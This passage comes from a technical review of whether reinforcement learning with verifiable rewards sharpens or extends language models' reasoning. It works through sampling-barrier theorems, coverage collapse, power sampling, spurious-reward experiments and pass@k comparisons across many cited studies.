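where $q$ is the base model and $y^*(x)$ the correct response to prompt $x$. It is the likelihood that the base model exceeds on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the prompts. Suppose a base model gives the correct response 1% of the time on 95 prompts out of 100 and does no better than random tokens on the other five. Then $Q(0.10)$ is 0.01, but $Q(0.03)$ is only $k^{-N}$. The number of reward queries needed for an overall error of $\varepsilon$ is about

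$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{Q(\varepsilon)},\, k^N\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

This model can easily get its error down to 10% but has no realistic chance of reaching 3%. The algorithm that achieves the bound first tries one response from the current policy. If that fails, it draws more from an even mixture of the base model and random tokens. A nearly matching lower bound holds for every learner that has access to the base model and gets a reward only for complete responses, so a better algorithm would not remove the barrier in the worst case.

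Better pretraining would not remove it either, according to another of their theorems. For some distributions of prompts, any pretraining method with too few examples leaves $Q(\varepsilon)$ at $k^{-N}$, while ordinary pretraining with somewhat more examples reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$ on its own. In such a case, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to add. Real problems can't all be like this, because reinforcement learning greatly raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score. On many problems, the base model evidently succeeds occasionally, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce.

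Process rewards can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. Suppose a checker reports after every token whether the response so far is correct. The model can then search for one token at a time, which takes about $k$ tries at each of $N$ positions. With $k = 32$ and $N = 128$, that is 4,096 tries instead of a number with 193 digits. The base model only has to give the correct next token a reasonable probability when all the previous tokens are correct, which is much easier than producing the whole response. The proof assumes a checker that never makes mistakes, and nobody has one for open-ended reasoning.

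Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared outcome and process rewards on an artificial task. The prompts clustered around 32 centres, and for four of them the base model's likelihood of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Over 4,000 training steps with 1,024 samples each, outcome rewards did not increase this likelihood for any of the four, while process rewards increased their average likelihood. Outcome rewards could be expected to fail here because about four million samples will almost never include a one-in-a-trillion response. The centres were also mutually perpendicular, which limits how much training on one can help with another.

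They also compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems. The post-trained model had higher estimated likelihoods across most of the difficulty range, but both models' estimates were zero on the hardest problems. They take this as a sign that post-training did not extend the model's support. The evidence is thin because they drew only 64 responses per problem, and a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time.

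The theory makes the strong simplifying assumptions that training adjusts only a final linear layer on top of fixed features and that each prompt has exactly one correct response. A real mathematics problem can have many correct write-ups, so $\alpha$ would have to be their combined probability. Foster and colleagues also assume fixed features, and they cite some evidence that features stay approximately fixed when deep networks are post-trained. If training changes the features, neither set of theorems applies directly.

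### The sampled distribution moves

The second premise of the sampling argument holds for a single step, but a training run has many. In a run as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, a strategy with probability 0.0001 on every problem would appear about once every 20 steps, or about 530 times in total, even if its probability never rose. Each success makes the next one a little more likely, so later steps sample from a different distribution than the starting model's.

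The effect is larger when a solution combines several unlikely moves. Suppose a hard problem requires two moves, each of which the model makes 1% of the time, so that it makes both once in 10,000 attempts. If the first move alone solves some easier problems, training on those problems might raise that move's probability to 90%. The model would then make both moves nearly once in 100 attempts, and a group of 16 responses would include a success about one time in seven, compared with one time in 625 before the training.

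But training can also make the best strategy less likely. Suppose the model has a 0.1 probability of choosing a strategy that always succeeds and a 0.6 probability of choosing a familiar one that succeeds 90% of the time. The remaining 0.3 is spread thinly over many strategies that always fail. The average reward is 0.64. By the formula above, the push is 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 on the perfect strategy and 0.6 × 0.26 = 0.156 on the familiar one. A strategy's probability grows only if its push is greater than the probability-weighted average push, which is about 0.097. The perfect strategy therefore becomes less likely, even though the expected reward is rising.

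*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this coverage collapse and constructs a problem in which it is severe. The starting model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best response. Plain policy gradient then makes that response exponentially rare while the expected reward rises throughout, and it takes exponentially many steps to recover. Neither noise nor interference between responses causes this, because the gradients are exact and each response has its own adjustable score. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve is too weak to keep the best response from becoming rare.

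The theorem describes one constructed case, and the paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, strong KL penalties avoid the collapse if the developer keeps replacing the reference model with the latest policy. Still, the theorem is a serious reason to doubt that a long training run will eventually find the better strategy. A model can start with good coverage, improve its average score, and end up less likely to produce the best response than before training.

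### Learning carries over between problems

A model produces all its responses with the same weights, so reinforcing one response also changes the probabilities of responses to other problems. The third premise would be true if training could instead adjust each response separately.

Suppose a task consists of repeating one kind of step, and the model gets each step right with the same probability, independently of the others. Its success rate on a whole problem is then that probability multiplied by itself once for every step:

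| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 0.08% | 0.00006% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 45% |

At 70% accuracy per step, the model solves a 40-step problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, so in practice it will never sample a success. But it solves a five-step problem one time in six, so nearly every group of 16 attempts contains a success. If training on five-step problems raises its accuracy per step to 98%, the model will solve 40-step problems 45% of the time, even though it was never rewarded for solving one.

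Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove that something similar happens in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The network must apply a list of operations to a given state in the right order. It can already apply a single operation, and reinforcement learning only has to teach its attention to pick the right one at each step. The reward depends only on the final state.

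The sampling argument holds up well if the network trains only on long lists. At the start, the network does no better than chance, and the gradient is exponentially small in the length of the list. In most of the few successes, a wrong sequence of states happens to end in the right state, so reinforcing them teaches the network nothing useful. Supervised fine-tuning on the intermediate states gets the network above chance.

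Mixing lengths changes the outcome because the network learns the short lists first, and the attention it develops for them is the same attention that longer lists require. If each length is only a moderate multiple of the one before, say two or three times as long, the network starts to succeed at the next length while the shorter one still provides a useful gradient. Huang, Wen and colleagues call this a relay. It takes training up to the longest lists without anyone arranging the problems in order.

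When the gaps between list lengths are large, the network still learns to handle the longer lists, but far more slowly. After mastering one length, it gets almost no reward on the next for a long time, even though continued training on the short lists is sharpening its attention. Eventually the reward on the longer lists jumps. Someone who stopped the run during the plateau would wrongly conclude that the network could not learn the longer problems.

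This is a favourable case for the objection, because the network already has the one basic skill it needs and every problem uses that skill in the same way. A hard problem that depends on an idea absent from all the easier ones would get no such help. In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's theory, all prompts also share weights, but the barrier remains because their worst case needs only some distribution of prompts on which sharing does not help enough. Experiments are needed to show how closely real mathematics and programming problems resemble either extreme. In one such test, Huang, Wen and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths. The models progressed steadily from short numbers to long ones when the range of lengths was smooth, but when there were wide gaps between the lengths, performance on the longer numbers stayed flat for long periods and in some cases never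 improved much.

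## What it means to sharpen or to extend an ability

According to the sampling argument, training stays within what the starting model already samples. Testing this requires a rule for deciding what the starting model could already do, but the most obvious rule is useless.

### Support and sampling budgets

The obvious rule is to look at a model's support, the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. Training would then add something new if it made an impossible response possible. But this never happens, because a softmax gives every finite response some probability both before and after training. (Many evaluators cut off the least likely tokens when they sample, which does create zeros, but they can undo that by changing a setting.)

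Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, replace support with something an evaluator can measure. Let $s(x)$ be the chance that one response to problem $x$ passes the check. They call a problem accessible at resolution $\epsilon$ if $s(x) > \epsilon$. In practice, they draw $n$ responses per problem and define a model's empirical support as the set of problems with at least one success:

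$$\widehat{A}_n(\pi) = \Big\{x : \sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x, y_i) > 0\Big\}, \qquad y_i \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x).$$

Problems with a success rate far below $1/n$ rarely get in.

Given a budget of $n$ samples per problem, training sharpens a model on a problem if the starting model already solves it within the budget and the trained model solves it more often. Training extends the model if the starting model fails in all $n$ attempts and the trained model succeeds. Wu and colleagues call extension "expansion", and they call it "shrinkage" when the trained model no longer solves a problem that the starting model solved. In their comparisons of published models, the trained models lost more problems than they gained.

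Chance alone can make reinforcement learning appear to extend a model's ability. Suppose a model has the same success rate on a problem before and after training, 1 in 1,024, and gets 1,024 attempts each time. It has a 63% chance of at least one success in each set of attempts, so 23% of the time it succeeds only after training, and the evaluator records an extension that did not occur. A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. After 1,024 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.29% (at 95% confidence), and after 8,192 failures, as high as 0.04%.

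### From one in a million to nine in ten

Whether training counts as sharpening or extending an ability depends on how many samples the evaluator draws from the starting model, so a claim of either kind has no definite meaning without that number. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to nine in ten. With 1,024 samples, the starting model has a 0.1% chance of solving the problem at least once, so an evaluator would almost certainly record an extension. With ten million samples, the starting model would almost certainly succeed at least once, and the same change would count as sharpening.

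The number of samples drawn during training is an especially informative budget. If a run draws 10,000 responses to a problem that the starting model solves once in a million attempts, the run is very unlikely to have started from a chance success on that problem. If the trained model still solves it, learning on other problems probably made the solution more likely first. That would be evidence against the sampling argument's third premise, even though the starting model could in principle have produced the solution.

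A program that types random tokens is a more extreme case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it produces a particular 100-token solution about once in $10^{470}$ attempts, but given enough attempts it would solve every problem that has a written solution. Under the rule of strict support, training could therefore turn this program into an excellent mathematician without adding any new ability. Saying that an ability was already there is a substantial claim only if it means the ability appeared at some practical rate.

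A very large budget lets random guessing succeed when the check covers only a short answer. A program that prints random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would solve 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 tries and more than 99.9% within 8,192. Its empirical support would be almost complete, although it does no mathematics. So either the budget has to be large enough to catch rare successes but small enough that guessing rarely works, or someone has to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

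### Sharpening without a reward

The strictest form of sharpening uses nothing except the base model's own probabilities. It raises the probability of every complete response to a power $\alpha > 1$ and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

If one response is twice as likely as another under the base model, it is 16 times as likely at $\alpha = 4$. The ranking of responses by probability never changes. The formula doesn't include a reward, so this kind of sharpening helps only when responses that are likely under the base model also tend to be correct.

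Sharpening can even make a model less accurate. If a base model gives one wrong response with probability 10% and 90 different correct responses with probability 1% each, it is right 90% of the time. Sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ raises each probability to the fourth power, so the wrong response has a weight of $0.1^4 = 0.0001$, while the correct ones together have $90 \times 0.01^4 = 0.0000009$. After these weights are normalized, the model is wrong about 99% of the time.

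Lowering the temperature differs from sampling from the power distribution because it sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, without accounting for the continuations each token leads to. Suppose a response can open with step A (probability 0.4), which always leads to the same continuation, or with step B (probability 0.6), which leads to three equally likely continuations. Each complete response through B then has a probability of 0.2. At $\alpha = 4$, sampling from the power distribution produces A 84% of the time, because the response through A is the most likely complete response. Sampling at the corresponding temperature of 1/4 produces B 84% of the time, because the choice between A and B depends only on their initial probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

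Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning this distribution could provide without training. They could not sample from it directly because its denominator is a sum over every possible response, so they used a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which starts with a draft and repeatedly makes random changes to it. For each change, the sampler picks a position in the draft, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable each version is under the base model. With their settings, the method generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

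They compared the results with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex, so for the GRPO models it tests a subject outside their training:

| Accuracy on one attempt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 40.0% | 21.3% |
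| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 50.8% | 73.2% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 40.6% | 13.4% |

On MATH500, power sampling improved the Qwen model's score by 87% as much as GRPO did. Low temperature alone achieved 67% of GRPO's gain, so a large part of the improvement came from making the model's choices less random. The Phi results are a weaker comparison, because GRPO hardly improved that model even on the subject it trained on. Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. With many samples per problem, it solved about as many MATH500 problems as the base model, while the GRPO model solved fewer.

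*Power-SMC* (2026) later sampled from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster than the earlier method, and was at least as accurate in 13 of 16 comparisons. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the base model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

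*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested power sampling on harder problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and compared the base and trained models on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per response. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Power sampling brought no consistent gain. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always taking the most likely token scored 13.3%. On the 2024 problems it scored 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 16.7% for always taking the most likely token. It did help on MATH-500, but across three pairs of models it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. These results differ from Karan and Du's partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline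 already had some of the benefit of lower randomness.

The sampler also had trouble with long responses. On AIME, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The method only approximates the power distribution, so these results do not establish how well exact samples would do.

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used both models to generate each response. At every position, each model ranked the possible next tokens given the text so far. If both ranked the same token first, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model supplied its top-ranked token. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, which recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% interval of 77% to 109%.

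Every one of these joint responses began with "Alright", the trained model's habitual opening. To see how much that word contributed, the team made the base model start with it and then left the model alone. They ran several other variations on the same 120 problems:

| How the response was produced | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
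| Trained model's top token wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is rough because the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run, and starting with "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. As a control, the third row replaces a random choice with the base model's most likely token, which added 1.5 points. Using the trained model's token instead added another 3.7 points. So most of the benefit after the opening came from the trained model's choice of token rather than from reduced randomness.

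A rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas did harm, even though the trained model writes the word nearly six times per response. The rule added the word whether or not there was anything to check. In the successful joint responses the team examined, words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up only about 2% of the changes, and three quarters were ordinary rewording.

In a typical joint response, 4% is about 250 tokens. At each of those positions the base model preferred a different token, so it gave the borrowed one a probability of at most one half. Its chance of making all 250 choices by itself is then at most $2^{-250}$, or about one in $10^{75}$. The 4% figure therefore doesn't show that the base model was already close to producing the solutions by itself. The low probability doesn't show that they were out of reach either, because any long response is very unlikely word for word,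 and many of the changes only affected the wording.

Repeated sampling gives better evidence on novelty. The joint method solved 19 problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, but 16 attempts is a small sample. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. By that measure, reinforcement learning had mostly sharpened the model. The power-sampling result shows that the base model's own probabilities could not easily reproduce this sharpening. The reward supplied information about which of the likely continuations worked.

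The joint method solved 67.5% of the problems in 256 attempts, clearly more than the trained model, but its lead over the base model is uncertain (95% interval −0.3 to +10.7 points). The result shows that the trained model's choices can be useful on problems it rarely solves by itself. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that reinforcement learning created reasoning the base model lacked.

### Gains from random rewards

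If a reward carries no information about which responses are correct, any improvement must come from something else. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. The score rose by 24.1 points when they rewarded incorrect answers and by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct ones. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers often did not improve Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

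The team traced the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a solution as a computer program but never runs it. Qwen2.5-Math models already did this in 65% of their responses, and it correlates with higher accuracy in those models. The rate rose above 90% after training with spurious rewards.

Random rewards can strengthen one habit over another even though every response gets an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping therefore leaves more room to raise the probability of tokens the model already favors.

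Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived bounds on the clipping effect and argue that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. In their account, clipping makes the model's choices less varied, which by itself does not guarantee better answers. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so the gains are not confined to Qwen-Math. However, they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made models worse.

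A third explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the gains from random rewards largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME. Training with random rewards might therefore make a model more likely to recall answers it had memorized, though contamination alone would not explain gains in models that show little sign of it.

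Some of the improvement may also reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format, which wraps each question in special markers, considerably lowered the scores of Qwen base models. A poor choice of format can therefore make training look more effective than it was. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that a trained model should at least outperform its starting model when the starting model is prompted well.

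These explanations are compatible, and the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two tasks but not on others, which suggests that the effect depends on the combination of model and task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training questions with random tokens in a random-reward experiment. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the prompt can bring out behaviour that random updates then strengthen.

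Random rewards are most useful as a control when testing whether training extended a model's ability. If random rewards produce a 21-point gain and correct rewards a 29-point gain, the larger gain is poor evidence that the model learned new mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several model families. But similar gains don't prove that two runs changed a model in the same way. *Mirage or Method?* found that correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B write code less often on logic puzzles, while random rewards had no significant effect on how often it wrote code.

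### Openings that a trained model stops using

Sharpening makes some correct solutions more likely and others less likely. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, looked for the point in a response where a model loses the others. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, the player might have to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A computer can list every solution to such a puzzle, so researchers can measure what share of them a model finds.

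They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and drew 320 responses to each of 150 puzzles:

| | Before training | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| pass@256 | 22.8% | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all solutions found | 9.7% | 33.7% | 11.1% |

After step 50, the model became much more reliable but found only a third as many of the possible solutions. The untrained model, however, found no more solutions than the final one, largely because fewer than 3% of its responses were in a valid format. The early gain in pass@256 would count as an extension on some puzzles, though much of it may come from learning the format.

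The loss occurred mainly at the first step of the solution. Zhou and Li grouped solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". They then measured the model's log-probability for computer-listed solutions at different stages of training. Between training steps 25 and 275, it fell by 4.5 nats per token in the part of the solution up to the end of the first operation, but by only 0.28 nats per token in the rest.

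The model could still use the openings it had stopped using. When it started on its own, the step-275 model completed a solution with a given opening 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, it succeeded 21.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the model at step 50. Supplying an opening gives away part of the answer, but choosing the remaining steps at random would succeed only about 7% of the time. For 28 openings that the step-275 model never used successfully in 320 attempts, supplying the opening led to a solution 53% of the time.

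Zhou and Li found a similar pattern in longer problems, even though a model has more chances there to go wrong after a good start. They took first calculations that a base model had used but its trained version had not, and gave them to trained models. The models completed correct solutions 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

A puzzle drops out of a model's empirical support when the model no longer solves it within the sampling budget, but the model may still be able to solve it from a workable opening. At step 275, the model failed to solve 33 of the puzzles it had solved at step 50, even with 2,048 samples each. Inserting a suitable opening into its failed attempts at these puzzles led to a correct solution 17.6% of the time.

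A base model that fails a problem 1,024 times may lack the ability to solve it, or it may almost never start its answer in a way that leads to a solution, as the effect of "Alright" suggests. A claim that reinforcement learning extended the model's ability is therefore stronger if the base model also fails with other prompts and openings.

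## Counting solvable problems before and after training

Telling sharpening from extension requires counting the problems the starting model can already solve. Yue and colleagues counted these for mathematics, programming and problems with images, and much of the later dispute is about how to interpret the counts.

Most of the trained models tested came from other groups. In mathematics, the starting models were Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Most of their trained versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that ran GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems and rewarded only correct answers. All models sampled at a temperature of 0.6, using only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per response. Each starting model and its trained version got the same prompt, with no worked examples.

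With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher. As the number of attempts, $k$, grew, the base models' scores rose faster and usually overtook those of the trained models after tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model led by nearly 30 points at $k=1$, but the base model eventually caught up. Scores at the largest $k$ are noisy because the team drew only that many samples per problem, but the same pattern appeared on many benchmarks.

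Published models differ in their data and settings, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves. They used six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. On 821 new Omni-MATH problems, the base model's pass@1 was 10.2%, and the six trained models scored between 23.8% and 28.1%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, 41 points above the best trained model's pass@1. Yue and colleagues take this gap as a sign that all six algorithms are far from making full use of what the base model can do.

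In these runs, pass@256 barely changed at first. The six trained models scored 67.0% to 69.7% on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six slightly beat the starting model on MATH500. The decline came with longer GRPO training:

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
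| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On new problems, the last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% over the same steps, so much of the later training seems to have fitted the model to those problems.

### From crossing curves to "no new ability"

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods don't produce fundamentally new reasoning and that the base model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. Crossing pass@k curves alone can't establish this, because pass@k is an average over problems and doesn't show which ones a model solved.

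Suppose a starting model solves each of 80 problems in 2% of attempts and never solves another 20. After training, it solves 60 of the 80 in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40 problems. Its pass@1 rises from 1.6% to 54%, but the starting model's pass@k overtakes the trained model's at about 69 samples per problem. Now suppose the trained model instead solves 50 of the 80 and ten of the other 20, again in 90% of attempts. The pass@k curves are the same as in the first case, but the trained model now solves ten problems that the starting model never solved.

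We can distinguish these cases by comparing which problems each model solved, and Yue and colleagues publish such lists for two sets of problems. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. These lists support their conclusion better than the curves do, though they cover few problems.

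The team also tested whether the base model would have produced the trained model's responses. They picked two AIME problems at random and generated 16 responses to each problem with each model. They then measured the responses' perplexity under the base model, which is low when the model gives the tokens of a text high probability on average. The trained model's responses were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable of the base model's own responses.

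This test covers only two problems, and a solution can have an ordinary perplexity even if the base model would almost never produce it. Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 995 of them a probability of 0.9 each and five decisive ones a probability of 0.001 each. The perplexity is 1.15, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. But the base model would make all five decisive choices only once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

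### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Checking only final answers may make the base model look more capable than it is. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that this is why base models catch up with trained ones. One of their examples is an AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480.

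Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. There were too many responses to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge them. They told it to look for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. The model judged each response three times, and they report results for three rules: at least one approval, a majority, or all three.

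They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model caught up again on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

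Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for correct answers can favour sound reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's responses reason correctly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the others reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. In large groups of responses, GRPO then gives sound reasoning an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound reasoning about −0.36. Training makes sound reasoning more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But this explains sharpening, because the model must already produce some sound reasoning for the reward to reinforce.

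The AIME result depends heavily on the judge. With 1,024 responses to a problem, one mistaken approval is enough to count the problem as solved. Requiring three approvals of the same response would make such mistakes very rare if the verdicts were independent, as Wen and colleagues assume in their calculation, but a model that judges the same text three times will probably repeat some of its mistakes. The judge might also favor the trained model's style, since it treats missing steps as errors. However, the team checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems.

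Yue and colleagues had expected the objection about lucky answers. They read the successful responses to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, and counted the problems with at least one sound solution:

| Hardest solved problems | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| 2024 AIME | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Problems with images | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

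For the AIME, they first removed 12 of the 30 problems because the base model could occasionally guess the answer without any working. They also left out one of the base model's solutions because it was too ambiguous to judge. There is no sign in the counts that luck helped the starting models more than the trained ones. However, the counts are small, and the AIME check used a 7B model, whereas Wen and colleagues studied a 32B one.

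Even a careful reader can find it hard to judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. Yue and colleagues print two base-model solutions to AIME problems as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model sets up the right equation but adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905 for another sum. The two errors cancel, so the final answer is correct. A strict judge would reject this solution, but someone checking mainly the method might accept it.

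Programming avoids most of this difficulty, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues tested two trained programming models and found the same pattern as in mathematics. Wen and colleagues, however, cite AceReason-Nemotron, which reported that reinforcement learning improved pass@k up to 1,024 samples, with a lasting gap on a programming benchmark. Flawed reasoning probably inflates starting models' scores on the AIME, but it can't be the whole reason they catch up, because it doesn't explain Yue and colleagues' programming results.

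### Problems the starting model fails 1,024 times

A benchmark can't show much improvement in which problems a model can solve if the starting model already solves nearly all of them. Qwen2.5-7B solved 96.2% of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so training could add at most 3.8 points. On Omni-MATH, nearly a third of the problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts, yet the best of the six algorithms raised the score by only 0.6 points, so a ceiling doesn't explain the small gain there.

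Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a benchmark to avoid the ceiling effect. They started with 53,682 problems from two existing collections and kept those that had whole-number answers, needed no picture and were not multiple choice. They then dropped every problem that a 7B model solved within 16 attempts and took a random sample of the rest. To weed out wrong answer keys, they kept a problem only if one of two stronger OpenAI models reached the listed answer. After they removed duplicates of standard test questions, 184 problems remained.

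They then drew 1,024 responses to each problem from 21 models. At least one model failed each of 181 problems, and all 11 models that they class as base models failed 41. The problems are not especially hard for people, with a median GPT-5 difficulty rating of 4 out of 10. They also had to guard against faulty grading. For example, some common checking programs read only the first boxed answer in a response, so they mark a model wrong when it corrects itself.

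For each trained model, Mayilvahanan and colleagues report the share of its starting model's failures that it now solves. The share was 5% to 10% for three 1.5B models and 21% for the 7B model Skywork-OR1. They do not report losses, because this measure leaves out the problems that the starting model solved. But the losses follow from their totals for all 181 problems:

| Trained model | Starting model failed | Newly solved after training | No longer solved after training |
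|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 115 | 6 | 33 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | 115 | 9 | 31 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | 115 | 11 | 38 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 99 | 21 | 25 |

Some of the gains and losses must be luck. If training had changed nothing, they would be roughly equal. For the 1.5B models, losses are three to six times as common as gains, so training clearly narrowed the set of problems they solve. For Skywork-OR1, gains and losses nearly balance. Its developers trained it at a higher temperature and adjusted the training to control entropy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that this gave the model more room to explore.

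The newly solved problems do not prove that training extended what the models can solve, either. Given another 1,024 responses, each starting model would also solve some of the problems it failed the first time, and the trained model would have to solve more of them than that. The two Nemotron models come from ProRL, an unusually long training run, and the second version's longer training added only two newly solved problems.

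### Learning from a stronger teacher

Small models can learn to solve many of these problems through distillation, which means fine-tuning them on responses written by a stronger model. Qwen3-4B, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues describe as distilled, solved 66 of the 112 problems its base version had failed. Qwen3-8B solved 77 of 116. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat the base model at every $k$, whereas the base model overtook a version trained by reinforcement learning as $k$ increased.

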